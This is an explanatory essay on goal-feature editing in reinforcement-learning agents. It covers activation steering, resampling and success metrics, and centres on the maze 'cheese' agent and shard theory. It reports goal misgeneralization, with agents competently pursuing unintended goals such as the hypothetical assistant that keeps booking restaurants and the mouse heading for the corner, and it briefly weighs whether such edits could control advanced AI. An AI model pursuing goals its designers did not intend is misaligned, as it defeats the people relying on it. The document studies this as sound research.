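# Partial steerability as evidence about whether an agent's goal features have been fully identified

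## What it means to edit an agent's goal feature and count the successes

Researchers can try to redirect a trained AI agent by finding numbers in its neural network that seem to represent its goal and changing them while the network runs. Often the agent then heads for the new goal only some of the time, a result called partial steerability. This could mean that the researchers have found the agent's goal, part of it, or merely something that disturbs its behaviour.

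Most of the agents in question are trained by reinforcement learning. A program acts in an environment, a scoring rule rewards the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that rewarded actions become more likely. The result is a policy, a function that takes an observation and returns a probability for each available action. For example, a maze agent's policy takes a picture of the maze and returns probabilities for up, down, left and right. Here the policy is a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, and the network uses them to compute activations, the numbers each layer produces from an observation on the way to the action probabilities. The activations therefore change with what the agent sees. In a convolutional network, the type built for images and game boards, the activations are arranged in channels. Each channel is a grid laid out like the scene, so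 a number in the upper left of the grid mostly concerns the upper left of the scene.

Researchers often study what activations represent by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One of their probes takes the 32 activations for a single square and predicts which way the agent will next push a box off it. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficients define a direction in activation space. As Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the network uses it.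 Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes to match. A goal feature is an activation, channel or direction that someone claims represents the agent's goal or the goal's location, and editing it tests that claim.

The interest in goals comes largely from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) described agents that kept their skills in unfamiliar surroundings but used them to go to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical everyday example. An AI assistant learns to schedule Alice's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she tends to meet her friends in restaurants, so "book a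 restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice prefers" lead to the same bookings. When the pandemic arrives, Alice wants video calls, but the assistant competently goes on reserving tables.

Nobody could have told the two goals apart by watching the assistant during training, which is why one would want to look inside the network. But the definition that Shah and colleagues use is based only on behaviour and does not require the network to represent its goal. An agent might act as though it wanted restaurants even if no single place in the network represented "restaurants". Anyone who claims to have found such a place needs separate evidence for it.

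### Three kinds of edit

An edit changes the agent's activations during a run but not its weights, so switching the edit off restores the original agent. Different kinds of edits differ in what else they hold fixed.

The bluntest kind of edit overwrites an activation with a number the experimenter chooses. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) set one of a layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, at the grid position where they wanted the agent to go. The observation, the weights and the layer's other activations stay the same, and the later layers compute as usual from the altered state. The size of the edit, here +5.5, is called the dose. The method doesn't guarantee that the network ever produces such a value by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues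 (2025) mention experiments that multiply features by as much as fifteen.

A second option is to add a direction. In the notation of *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026), the edit replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α the dose. The direction may come from a probe's coefficients, or from subtracting the average activations in one situation from those in another. The edit leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The old goal signal also stays, since the edit only adds to it. Bush and colleagues use this edit with a probe's direction. Taufeeque and colleagues instead raise the probe's reading for the desired move just far enough to reach a chosen level, and set its readings for the competing moves to zero. They report that a high dose can make the agent act at random and that a low one may do nothing, so a success rate always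 applies to a feature at a particular dose.

Resampling replaces some of a network's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs a language model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The language, the grammar and the fact that the answer is a city stay fixed because both inputs share them. In a maze, the donor run, which supplies the saved activations, would be one where the goal is elsewhere. A donor with the goal in the same place serves as a check, because swapping in its activations should leave behaviour unchanged.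 McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, add that the effect has to be averaged over several donors.

Resampling has no edit strength to tune, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that it tends to take a network less far from its normal states than zeroing activations does. However, the pairs of cases must be chosen carefully. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved either the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the best actions before and after the move did not overlap and the unedited agent chose a best action both times. Without those conditions, an unchanged action might mean only that the same action suited both cases, or that the agent was already bad at the task.

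### Four units of success

A 70 percent success rate for an edit means little unless the experimenters say what they counted. The experiments on agents count successes in at least four units, which are not interchangeable.

One way to count successes is to check whether the agent's most probable action changes at a single decision. This is easy to measure, but the new action need not be the intended one. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, counted all changes and intended changes separately when they resampled a stretch of a language model's activations in a grid world. The top action changed in 25.0 percent of pairs, and changed to the donor's action in 20.8 percent. Deleting a component of the network, an edit with no target action, changed the top action in up to 29.2 percent of cases, so counting every change can score damage higher than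 steering. Counting top actions also ignores the size of the effect, a weakness of all such discrete measures according to Heimersheim and Nanda. An edit that raises the desired action's probability from 5 to 45 percent counts as no change if a rival action stays at 50 percent, while a rise from 49 to 51 percent counts as a full success.

Another unit keeps the probabilities and follows them along a whole path. Mini and colleagues define the normalized path probability as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to each correct action on the shortest path to a target. For a path of n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

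P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the n-th root makes short and long paths comparable: if every step has probability 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the target is five steps away or fifty. It also makes the score look better than the walk. Over 20 steps at 0.9, the chance of making every correct move in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. An even chance of a clean 20-step walk would take about 0.966 per step. (An agent that strays may turn round and arrive anyway, so 12 percent is the chance of walking the path without deviation, not the chance of getting there.)

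The score also does not show where the edit fails. Nineteen steps at 0.99 and one junction at 0.05 give a score of roughly 0.85, and so do twenty steps at 0.85 each. In the first case, the edit fails at the only step where the agent has a real choice.

Bush and colleagues count success by whole episodes. They built Sokoban levels with a short solution and a long one, edited the agent's apparent plan to favour the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. This standard is demanding, since a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. But they repeated part of the edit at every step, so a success cannot be credited to a single intervention.

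The most generous way to count successes gives credit if the agent can be made to take any one of several alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect individual moves in Sokoban. Edits based on their box-direction probe took effect in 49.3 percent of cases when averaged over the alternative directions, and in 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternatives and counted a success if at least one worked. For a probe of the agent's own movements, the figures were 7.1 and 20.7 percent. They used the second count because the network seemed to resist pushes that would get a box stuck, and an edit should not be counted as a failure for not causing a mistake. But the extra attempts alone would bring most of the improvement, since three independent tries at 49.3 percent would yield at least one success about 87 percent of the time, and three at 7.1 percent about 20 percent of the time.

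### Failing environments and failing decisions

Even with the unit settled, different patterns of success can produce the same average. Suppose an edit succeeds at 70 percent of the decisions across ten mazes with ten decisions each. It might succeed at every decision in seven mazes and at none in the other three, or it might have a 70 percent chance of succeeding at each decision in every maze. If reaching the new goal requires all ten decisions to succeed, the agent gets there in seven mazes out of ten under the first pattern and, if the decisions are independent, in about 3 out of 100 under the second. Reporting both the per-decision and whole-episode success rates therefore helps distinguish the two patterns.

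Neither pattern of failure identifies the cause by itself, but each suggests a different place to look. When the edit fails in whole environments, something about those environments probably determines whether it works, such as the layout, the distance to some other attraction, or a kind of situation in which the network relies on a goal representation that the edit did not touch. The researcher can look for what the three mazes where the edit failed have in common and try to predict the next failure. When failures are scattered through every environment, the edit has some influence everywhere, and the researcher needs to examine individual decisions to see whether the failures were close calls and whether a stronger edit would have changed them.

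Steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a language model's activations, can work on average and still fail on many individual examples. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study to report how steering's effect varies from example to example, and it found that some concepts did not respond to steering at all. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the average shift was in the desired direction, but about a third of the samples moved the opposite way, ranging from 3 percent in some datasets to 50 percent in others. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), traced part of the difference between datasets to how the vectors are made. A steering vector is an average of many activation differences, and fewer samples move the wrong way when those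 differences point in similar directions.

If the decisions within a maze succeed or fail together, a hundred decisions in ten mazes are not a hundred independent trials. Similarly, Bush and colleagues used 200 levels of each type, but these were 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions, so they provide as much evidence as somewhere between 25 and 200 separate environments.

### Floor and ceiling

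A success rate also has to be compared with a baseline, which is the rate with no edit or with a random edit of the same size. This baseline is rarely zero. Poupart and colleagues trained a small agent that could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. It took the upper route with probability 0.43 with no edit and 0.45 under a random edit. One existing steering method raised this only to 0.49, so the agent would have taken the upper route nearly as often without it. Okcu and colleagues found that a direction meant to produce a particular action did so in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size.

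The success rate of random edits can vary widely. In the Sokoban experiments of Bush and colleagues, the average success rate with random probes ranged from 4.1 to 33.7 percent depending on the layer and the type of level, with standard deviations as high as 38 percentage points. A baseline from a single random edit would be nearly worthless in those experiments.

The ceiling is the success rate when the experimenters move the real goal object and edit nothing. It is needed because some agents do not reliably pursue even the real goal; the maze agent sometimes ignores the cheese it was trained to find. Suppose an agent reaches a real goal in 80 mazes out of 100. An edit that succeeds in 72 is then 8 short of the ceiling, rather than 28 short of a perfect score. Arghal and colleagues keep only cases in which the unedited agent already acted optimally, which in effect sets their ceiling at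 100 percent. Placing a result between two such reference points is an established practice in interpretability. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a network that makes predictions from tables of data, divides the change an edit causes by the full difference between a corrupted run and a clean one. The recovered share is calculated in the same way, using the floor and ceiling.

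A success rate that stays clearly above the floor and clearly below 100 percent has three main possible explanations. The edit may change the goal, while a competing drive, some other tendency the agent has learned, still determines some of the agent's decisions. The researchers may have found only part of the goal representation, so the part they didn't edit still represents the old goal. Or the edit may be off-distribution, meaning that it puts the network in a state no natural input produces, in which case its successes and failures are equally doubtful evidence of how the agent normally works.

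## A maze agent that could be redirected only some of the time

In October 2023, Mini and colleagues reported what they believed was the first goal representation found in a trained policy network. The agent was a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. Changing a single activation often made the mouse walk to a place the researchers chose, but in some mazes the same change had no visible effect on its route.

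### A mouse trained with the cheese near one corner

The team took its agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for which Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen agents that differed in where the cheese could appear. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it has no memory. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and returns probabilities for moving in each of the four directions or standing still. The mouse always starts in the bottom left. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region.

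The size of that region affects what the agent learns. One of the other agents was trained with cheese only in the corner square itself, where going to the corner and going to the cheese earn exactly the same reward. It learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. With a 5×5 region, going to the corner is no longer enough, because the agent still has to find the cheese when it gets there. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that agents still used location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

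The 5×5 agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues tested it with the cheese anywhere in the maze, and looked at mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. In 5,239 such mazes, all with the cheese outside the training region, the mouse reached the cheese about 71 percent of the time. Otherwise it usually headed for the corner, and distances within the maze predicted fairly well which of the two it would choose. In a few mazes it settled somewhere else. The team at first dismissed these as exceptions but later decided that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" plus "go to the top right".

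So even real cheese draws this mouse off the corner route less than three-quarters of the time. An edit that imitated cheese perfectly would presumably do no better.

### Eleven channels picked by eye

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues built a maze editor and a display that showed these activations while they moved the cheese around. Channel 55 had a patch of positive values wherever they put the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When they set the whole channel to zero, the mouse pursued cheese slightly but reliably less across dozens of mazes, and they noticed no other effect. They then looked through all 128 channels and found ten more that visibly tracked the cheese.

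Picking channels by eye is a reasonable way to start, but it favours channels in which the cheese shows up as a blob in the right place. If the network also encoded the cheese's position in a pattern spread over many channels, each of those channels might look like noise. The eleven channels found are therefore better treated as a minimum for this layer, and other layers may also have channels that track the cheese.

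The eleven channels do not all have the same effect. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The team suspected that each channel feeds a slightly different computation, which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

### One activation set to +5.5

If the later layers used the positive patch in channel 55 to locate the cheese, then putting a positive value elsewhere in the channel should change where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5 at every step. They tried a range of values on a single maze and chose this one by hand before using it on others. The channel's 16×16 grid covers a 25×25 maze, so each activation corresponds to an area about one and a half squares wide, and the edit marks an approximate location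 rather than an exact square.

In several mazes the mouse walked to the marked place and ignored the real cheese. In others the edit failed, and the mouse usually went to the top right. In some of these mazes its most probable path did not change.

One obvious suspect is the real cheese, which still produced its own positive patch in channel 55 during these runs. Mini and colleagues also tried overwriting the entire channel with a flat negative value, except at the target. That erased the channel's trace of the real cheese, and the mouse became slightly less attracted to it, but redirection worked about as well as before. Whatever limited the edit, it was mostly not the leftover signal in channel 55. (The other ten channels still held the cheese's true position.)

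The team never counted how often the edited mouse reached its target. The closest figure is an offhand estimate from Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, in reply to a reader who had asked about the largest mazes. He guessed that edits to about eleven activations would succeed about 50 percent of the time for targets in the top left and about 14 percent for targets in the bottom right, but said he had not run the statistics. The gap is odd, since those corners are mirror images about the diagonal from the mouse's start to the top right. Either the network learned to treat up and right differently or the guess was wrong.

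The team measured the normalized path probability after removing the cheese, taking each open square as the target in turn, in 100 mazes. In 13×13 mazes, the single edit in channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, at a smaller dose of +1.0 each, raised it to 0.695. Scores fell as mazes got larger, although an early example had suggested that larger mazes might be easier.

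### Distance from the route to the corner

Those averages combine scores that vary strongly with the target's location. Mini and colleagues measured how many steps each target lay from the route between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner. When they edited seven of the eleven channels, which they called the effective ones, at a dose of +2.3, targets on the route scored about 0.9 and targets 25 steps away scored below 0.3.

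The shape of the mazes helps explain why distance from this route should matter. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct path leads to any target. That path follows the corner route for a while and leaves it at one junction, after which every step takes the mouse farther from the corner. Reaching a target 25 steps off the route therefore takes 25 consecutive moves away from the corner, where the unedited mouse tends to go. Reaching a target on the route takes no such moves, and the mouse would probably have passed through it anyway.

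The score falls with distance partly because the unedited mouse is also less likely to walk to remote squares, so a low score there need not mean that the edit had less effect. To account for this, the team divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio was above 1 at every distance, so the edit made the mouse more likely to take the path to its target however far away the target was.

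This result is weaker than it sounds because the score is an average per step. Suppose an edit raises the score for a 30-step path from 0.2 to 0.25. The chance of walking the whole path without a wrong move goes up about 800-fold, but it is still less than one in a billion billion. So an edit can have a real effect at every distance but practically never get the mouse to a distant target.

### Swapping in activations from other mazes

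Setting channel 55 to +5.5 by hand showed that the channel can influence the mouse, but not what it normally contributes. To test that, Mini and colleagues used resampling, which replaces a channel's activations with those from another maze. They hypothesized that the eleven channels affect the mouse's actions only through the position of the cheese. If so, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as though the cheese were there.

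They tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes and recorded how often the most probable action changed. It changed in 40 percent of cases when the donor maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. With 200 mazes, that gap is far too large to be chance, so the position of the cheese affects what these channels do.

It is harder to judge how much control 40 percent represents. The figure counts every change of action, including changes to an action that doesn't lead towards the donor's cheese. But the 60 percent that stayed the same includes cases where no change was needed. Sometimes the old and new cheese positions require the same move, and the team did not describe excluding such pairs, whereas Arghal and colleagues later excluded them in their own experiments. And if the mouse was already heading for the corner, swapping one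 remote cheese position for another should not change its course. Measuring how often the top action changes when the experimenters move the real cheese between the same positions would show how large an effect to expect at most. Without that measurement, 40 percent could be most of the available effect or less than half of it.

The published examples also suggest some caution about the successes. The mouse went to the donor's cheese location when it was near the top-right corner, but when it was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. A mouse that no longer detected the real cheese would also tend to go to the top right. Reaching a donor location near that corner is therefore weak evidence that resampling gave the mouse a new destination, because it might only have erased the old one. Bottom-right donors are a better test, and resampling mostly failed with them.

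### A smaller effect than the hypothesis predicted

A second resampling experiment covered every open square instead of only the decision square. For each of 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on each open square in turn, computed the action probabilities with and without the swapped activations, and averaged the size of the change. They repeated the procedure with eleven channels drawn at random from the rest of the layer.

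| Channels replaced | Average change, cheese in the same place | Average change, cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the donor's cheese made almost no difference for the random channels, but it mattered for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the hypothesis also predicts that the 0.88 percent should be close to zero, and it is higher than the figure for channels about which the team made no claim. By this measure, about 70 percent of the disturbance from a random donor remains even when the cheese hasn't moved. The team acknowledged that the numbers were somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate.

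Mini and colleagues suggested that they might have picked channels that influence behaviour unusually strongly in general, so that any tampering with them would show. They had a little evidence for this. Replacing channel 55 alone changed the action probabilities by 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 percent with the cheese elsewhere, while for channel 52, which they chose at random, both figures were 0.06 percent. Such a selection effect would explain why the cheese-tracking channels scored higher than the random ones, but not why the cheese-tracking channels respond to something other than the cheese.

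The team also pointed out that an average over squares can hide a few important changes among many trivial ones. The largest mazes have 337 open squares, so completely reversing the mouse's choice at one square moves the average by only 0.3 percentage points. One reversed decision per large maze would roughly account for the gap between 0.88 and 1.26 percent, and one decision can determine where the mouse ends up. A reader of the team's online write-up proposed giving more weight to the squares that the mouse visits most.

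The channels look more specific to the cheese's position at the decision squares, where the choice matters most. There, swaps that kept the cheese in place changed the top action about a quarter as often as swaps that moved it, whereas averaged over all squares they caused 70 percent as much change. But swaps that kept the cheese in place still changed the top action at decision squares 11 percent of the time, and the team concluded that the channels also affect the mouse weakly through something besides the cheese's position. The layout of the walls is a plausible candidate, since it is the main difference between two mazes with the cheese in the same spot. Some of the 11 percent may also be near-ties, in which any small disturbance would change the mouse's action. Replacing eleven random channels at the same decision squares would have helped estimate how many, but the team reported that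 control only for the average over all squares.

### Why only partly?

One reader asked Mini and colleagues why they called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might simply encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that by "motivation" he meant the whole chain of computation that leads the mouse to a place that depends on where the cheese is, so editing the believed location of the cheese also edits the motivation.

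The expected success rate depends on what channel 55 encodes. If it encodes the cheese's location, the edit makes the network register cheese where there is none, and the mouse should ignore this false cheese at least as often as it ignores real cheese. If it encodes a destination the mouse has already chosen, the edit should work nearly every time, and each failure would count against that interpretation. The mouse sometimes ignores both real cheese and the locations marked by the edit, which fits the first possibility better.

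A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), examined the last convolutional layer, which is much closer to the output. Channel 121 there acts as a signal to go up. In mazes like those in training, high activity in this channel almost always meant that the cheese was in that direction. When the cheese was elsewhere and activity was high, the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time, but usually missed the cheese. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it only from 40 to 52 percent. So by this late stage the network has channels that push the mouse in a direction, and apparently either the cheese or the corner can activate them.

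Mini and colleagues offered two explanations for their partial control. The first was that the network pursues several goals depending on the situation, which they also supported with edits that weakened the pull of the cheese or strengthened that of the corner. The second was that they had not found all the circuits that track the cheese, since moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more strongly than any of their edits. Either would make an edit fail far from the corner route, because at every additional step the corner could pull the mouse back or the incomplete cheese signal could fail to steer it. The effect of distance therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

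## Reading one: other drives compete with the edited goal

The researchers may have found the whole goal feature in an agent that also has other drives, which is the explanation most favorable to them. The mouse missed real cheese in about 29 percent of the mazes where it had to choose, so an edit that failed equally often could be a perfect edit of one drive among several.

People's motives also compete. Someone who loves cake will walk past a bakery when they are late for a train, which is no reason to doubt that they love cake. Similarly, a success rate of 71 percent might reflect the balance between the agent's drives rather than a gap in the researchers' account of the edited one.

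### Shard theory

The team that studied the maze agent took this idea from shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as influences on decision-making that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards and hold that reinforcement creates them. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, their brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a shard that favours the friend's company in similar situations.

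Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner describe the result as a kind of bidding. A shard that formed around drinking juice favours plans that lead to juice, and the final plan has to reconcile it with the other active shards. Such an agent may still foresee the consequences of its actions and choose accordingly, but it lacks a single objective that stays the same in every situation.

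Training rewarded the mouse only when it reached cheese near the top-right corner. Shard theory therefore suggests that its cheese shard will be most active when the cheese is close to both the mouse and that corner, and that a separate shard may favour the corner itself. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps to it, not the straight-line distance. Before the project began, Turner proposed checking whether straight-line distance affects the mouse's choice after accounting for the number of steps.

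### Three distances that predict the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues ran this check on the unedited agent, using the 5,239 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The eleven candidate measurements were mostly distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square. Six of them, each used alone, predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". For all six, the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the distance was greater.

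These distances tend to rise and fall together. For instance, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has a correlation of 0.89 with the straight-line distance between them. A regression on measurements this correlated can easily give one of them the wrong sign, so the team refitted the model on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the three measurements whose signs never changed. With these three, the model was right in 82.4 percent of the held-out mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

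The regression thus removed a little over a third of the errors made by always guessing the same outcome. This shows that the mouse's choice depends on the maze. No model could remove all the errors, because the agent samples its actions from the probabilities its network produces.

The three measurements do not contribute equally, as the accuracy after dropping each one shows.

| Measurements in the model | Accuracy |
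|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. The straight-line distance to the cheese, which Turner had singled out in advance, adds only 0.7 percentage points, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs the team could drop it without making the predictions worse. They repeated the regression on agents trained with different cheese regions. All thirteen agents, including the original, were less likely to seek the cheese when either of the other two distances was larger. The straight-line distance had no effect in three of them and a slightly positive effect in a fourth. Each of these regressions used only about 550 mazes and could have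 missed a small effect. Still, the evidence for the advance prediction is weaker than the headline result suggests, and the team eventually said they believed it only weakly.

The evidence on steps is better because the team changed the number of steps directly. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the two straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to pursue the cheese.

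None of this requires a second drive. A network whose only goal was cheese, but which was bad at working out paths, might use distance in the picture as a rough substitute for path length. It might also be worse at finding routes to cheese far from the corner because it never trained on any. In both cases, distances would predict the mouse's failures without a competing drive.

Channel 73, which is close to the network's output, shows how hard it is to tell a rival drive from a mistake. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found that this channel signals the mouse to go right, much as channel 121 signals it to go up. When activity in channel 73 was high at a decision square, the mouse went right 98 percent of the time. In mazes like those in training, going right then always led to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, it led to the cheese in 33 percent of mazes and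 to the corner in 65 percent. Perhaps the corner activates the channel by itself. Or the network may compute the direction of the cheese incorrectly, getting the answer that would have been correct in training.

The follow-up proposed that many such components each push for an action, some because of the cheese and some because of the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. A reader remarked that this was basically shard theory. The reply in *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* was that the theory fitted well but that the work had been written without it in mind. So someone who wasn't looking for shards reached a similar picture, though by studying the same network with the same software tools.

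### Two steering vectors

If the cheese and the corner exert separate influences, it should be possible to change one without the other. Mini and colleagues first tried this with what they called the cheese vector, the difference between a layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze:

c = h(cheese present) − h(cheese absent)

Mini and colleagues computed the vector c with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted it from the activations at every later step. At the starting square, algebra guarantees that this gives the activations for a maze without cheese. That guarantee doesn't hold at other squares, where the activations are different, yet the edit still worked. At the decision squares of 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability of the move towards the cheese. The effect was also unlike general disruption, because adding random numbers of similar size instead made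 the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent.

Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse any more likely to seek cheese.

Turner then looked for a similar vector for the corner. He took a maze, made a copy with a path opened to the extreme top right, and subtracted the network's activations on the original from its activations on the copy. Adding this top-right vector attracted the mouse to the corner, including in some mazes where it would normally have settled elsewhere. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one. With twenty times the vector, the mouse mostly tried to go down or left. Vectors often worked in other mazes too, although one from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one.

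Subtracting the top-right vector had essentially no effect. "I wish I knew why," Turner wrote.

When the team combined the two edits that did work, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the far corner. The edits had recognizably different effects. Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse behave much as it does in a maze with no cheese, where it often stops short of the extreme corner, and adding the top-right vector took it the rest of the way. This supports two separate influences, because if the network had only one internal balance between cheese and corner, both edits would presumably just tip it towards the corner.

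Combining the edits is a fairly easy test, though, because both send the mouse away from the cheese and towards the corner. Setting the two influences against each other would show more about how they compete. The obvious way to do that is to strengthen the pull of both the cheese and the corner, but adding the cheese vector has no effect.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested a reason for this. Subtracting the vector might signal to the network that there is no cheese at a certain place, while adding it would only signal the presence of cheese the network had already detected. This explanation predicts that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place. It did work when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector also had exactly the same effect as removing the cheese. But in a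 few it did not, so the explanation is at best a good approximation.

A similar explanation may work for the top-right vector, which represents a path to the extreme corner. The original maze has no such path, so adding the vector would give the network something new, but subtracting it would have nothing to remove. If so, subtracting it should weaken the pull of the corner in mazes that do have such a path.

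On this interpretation, both vectors change what the network registers about the maze but not the strength of its drives. This counts against the simplest version of the bidding picture, in which a stronger cheese signal produces a higher bid. If that version were right, adding the cheese vector should have drawn the mouse to the cheese in at least some mazes where the corner was only narrowly ahead. The later layers may not respond to increases in the signal beyond a certain level. If so, the vectors show that the cheese and the corner can each influence the mouse, but they don't provide a way to adjust how much each one matters.

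### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

The same doubt applies to the eleven channels, which may encode only a belief about where the cheese is. The reader who raised this objection about channel 55 added that editing beliefs would be an unreliable way to control a more capable agent, because the more complicated an agent's plans are, the harder it is to predict how it will respond to a changed belief. Turner agreed that redirecting very advanced AI in this way was probably impractical, and said he was more interested in how training builds motivations.

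On the belief account, edits at each location should fail to attract the mouse about as often as real cheese there does. For example, if real cheese attracts the mouse in 30 of 100 mazes when it is in the bottom right and in 95 when it is beside the corner, edits at those locations should succeed in about 30 and 95 mazes. Matching the average across locations would not be enough, since edits could work too often in one part of the maze and too rarely in another.

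The results only partly support this reading, because Mini and colleagues redirected the mouse more strongly with real cheese than with any of their edits. The corner was there in both conditions, so its pull alone cannot explain the difference. Competing drives can account for the failures with real cheese and a similar number of failures with the edits, but not for the additional failures that occur only with the edits.

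The mouse could also ignore real cheese without having a second drive. Throughout training, the cheese was near the top-right corner, and the network may have learned to expect it there. When the channels indicate cheese in the bottom right, that signal would compete with the expectation, and the mouse would have conflicting beliefs about where to satisfy its one drive.

A drive towards the corner is separate from the goal of getting cheese, so it could override an edit even if the researchers had found the whole goal feature. An expectation that cheese is near the corner is part of how the network represents the cheese's location, so if it overrides the edit, the eleven channels were only part of that representation. The agent trained with cheese only in the corner square shows that training can produce a drive towards the corner, but the behaviour of the agent trained on the 5×5 region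 is compatible with either explanation.

### Predicting failures in advance

If edits fail because of competing drives, they should fail mostly where one of those drives is strong, and the mouse should then follow that drive. The effect of distance from the corner route is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with an incomplete cheese signal.

For a more demanding test, researchers could use the regression on the unedited mouse to estimate how likely the mouse is to pursue real cheese at each square in a new maze. They could then edit the channels to indicate the same squares and compare the results with the estimates. If the edits failed mainly at squares where the mouse tends to ignore real cheese, that would support the competing-drives explanation. Failures at squares where the mouse almost always goes to real cheese would count against it.

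The predictions need to come first because researchers can easily invent a rival drive to explain any failure. If the mouse goes to the corner, they can say it has a corner drive, and if it stops halfway, they can say something there attracted it. Mini and colleagues may well be right that the agent has goals beyond the cheese and the corner, but a drive added to explain one odd destination doesn't explain anything else until someone uses it to predict another destination.

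The team's own statistics show how persuasive a mistaken explanation can be. Their first regression included a fourth measurement, the distance from the decision square to the corner. The mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was farther away, the opposite of what the team expected. A reader sensibly suggested that a distant corner is less attractive because it takes more effort to reach. After a more careful analysis, the team concluded that the effect was probably an artefact of using several closely related distances. By itself, the distance to the corner predicted the mouse's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

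Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, similarly found that agents trained in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, with the choice between them "often inexplicable". They nevertheless tried to identify subtle features of the environment that might determine the choice. With enough candidate features, some will match past choices by chance, so a proposed trigger needs testing in environments that weren't used to find it.

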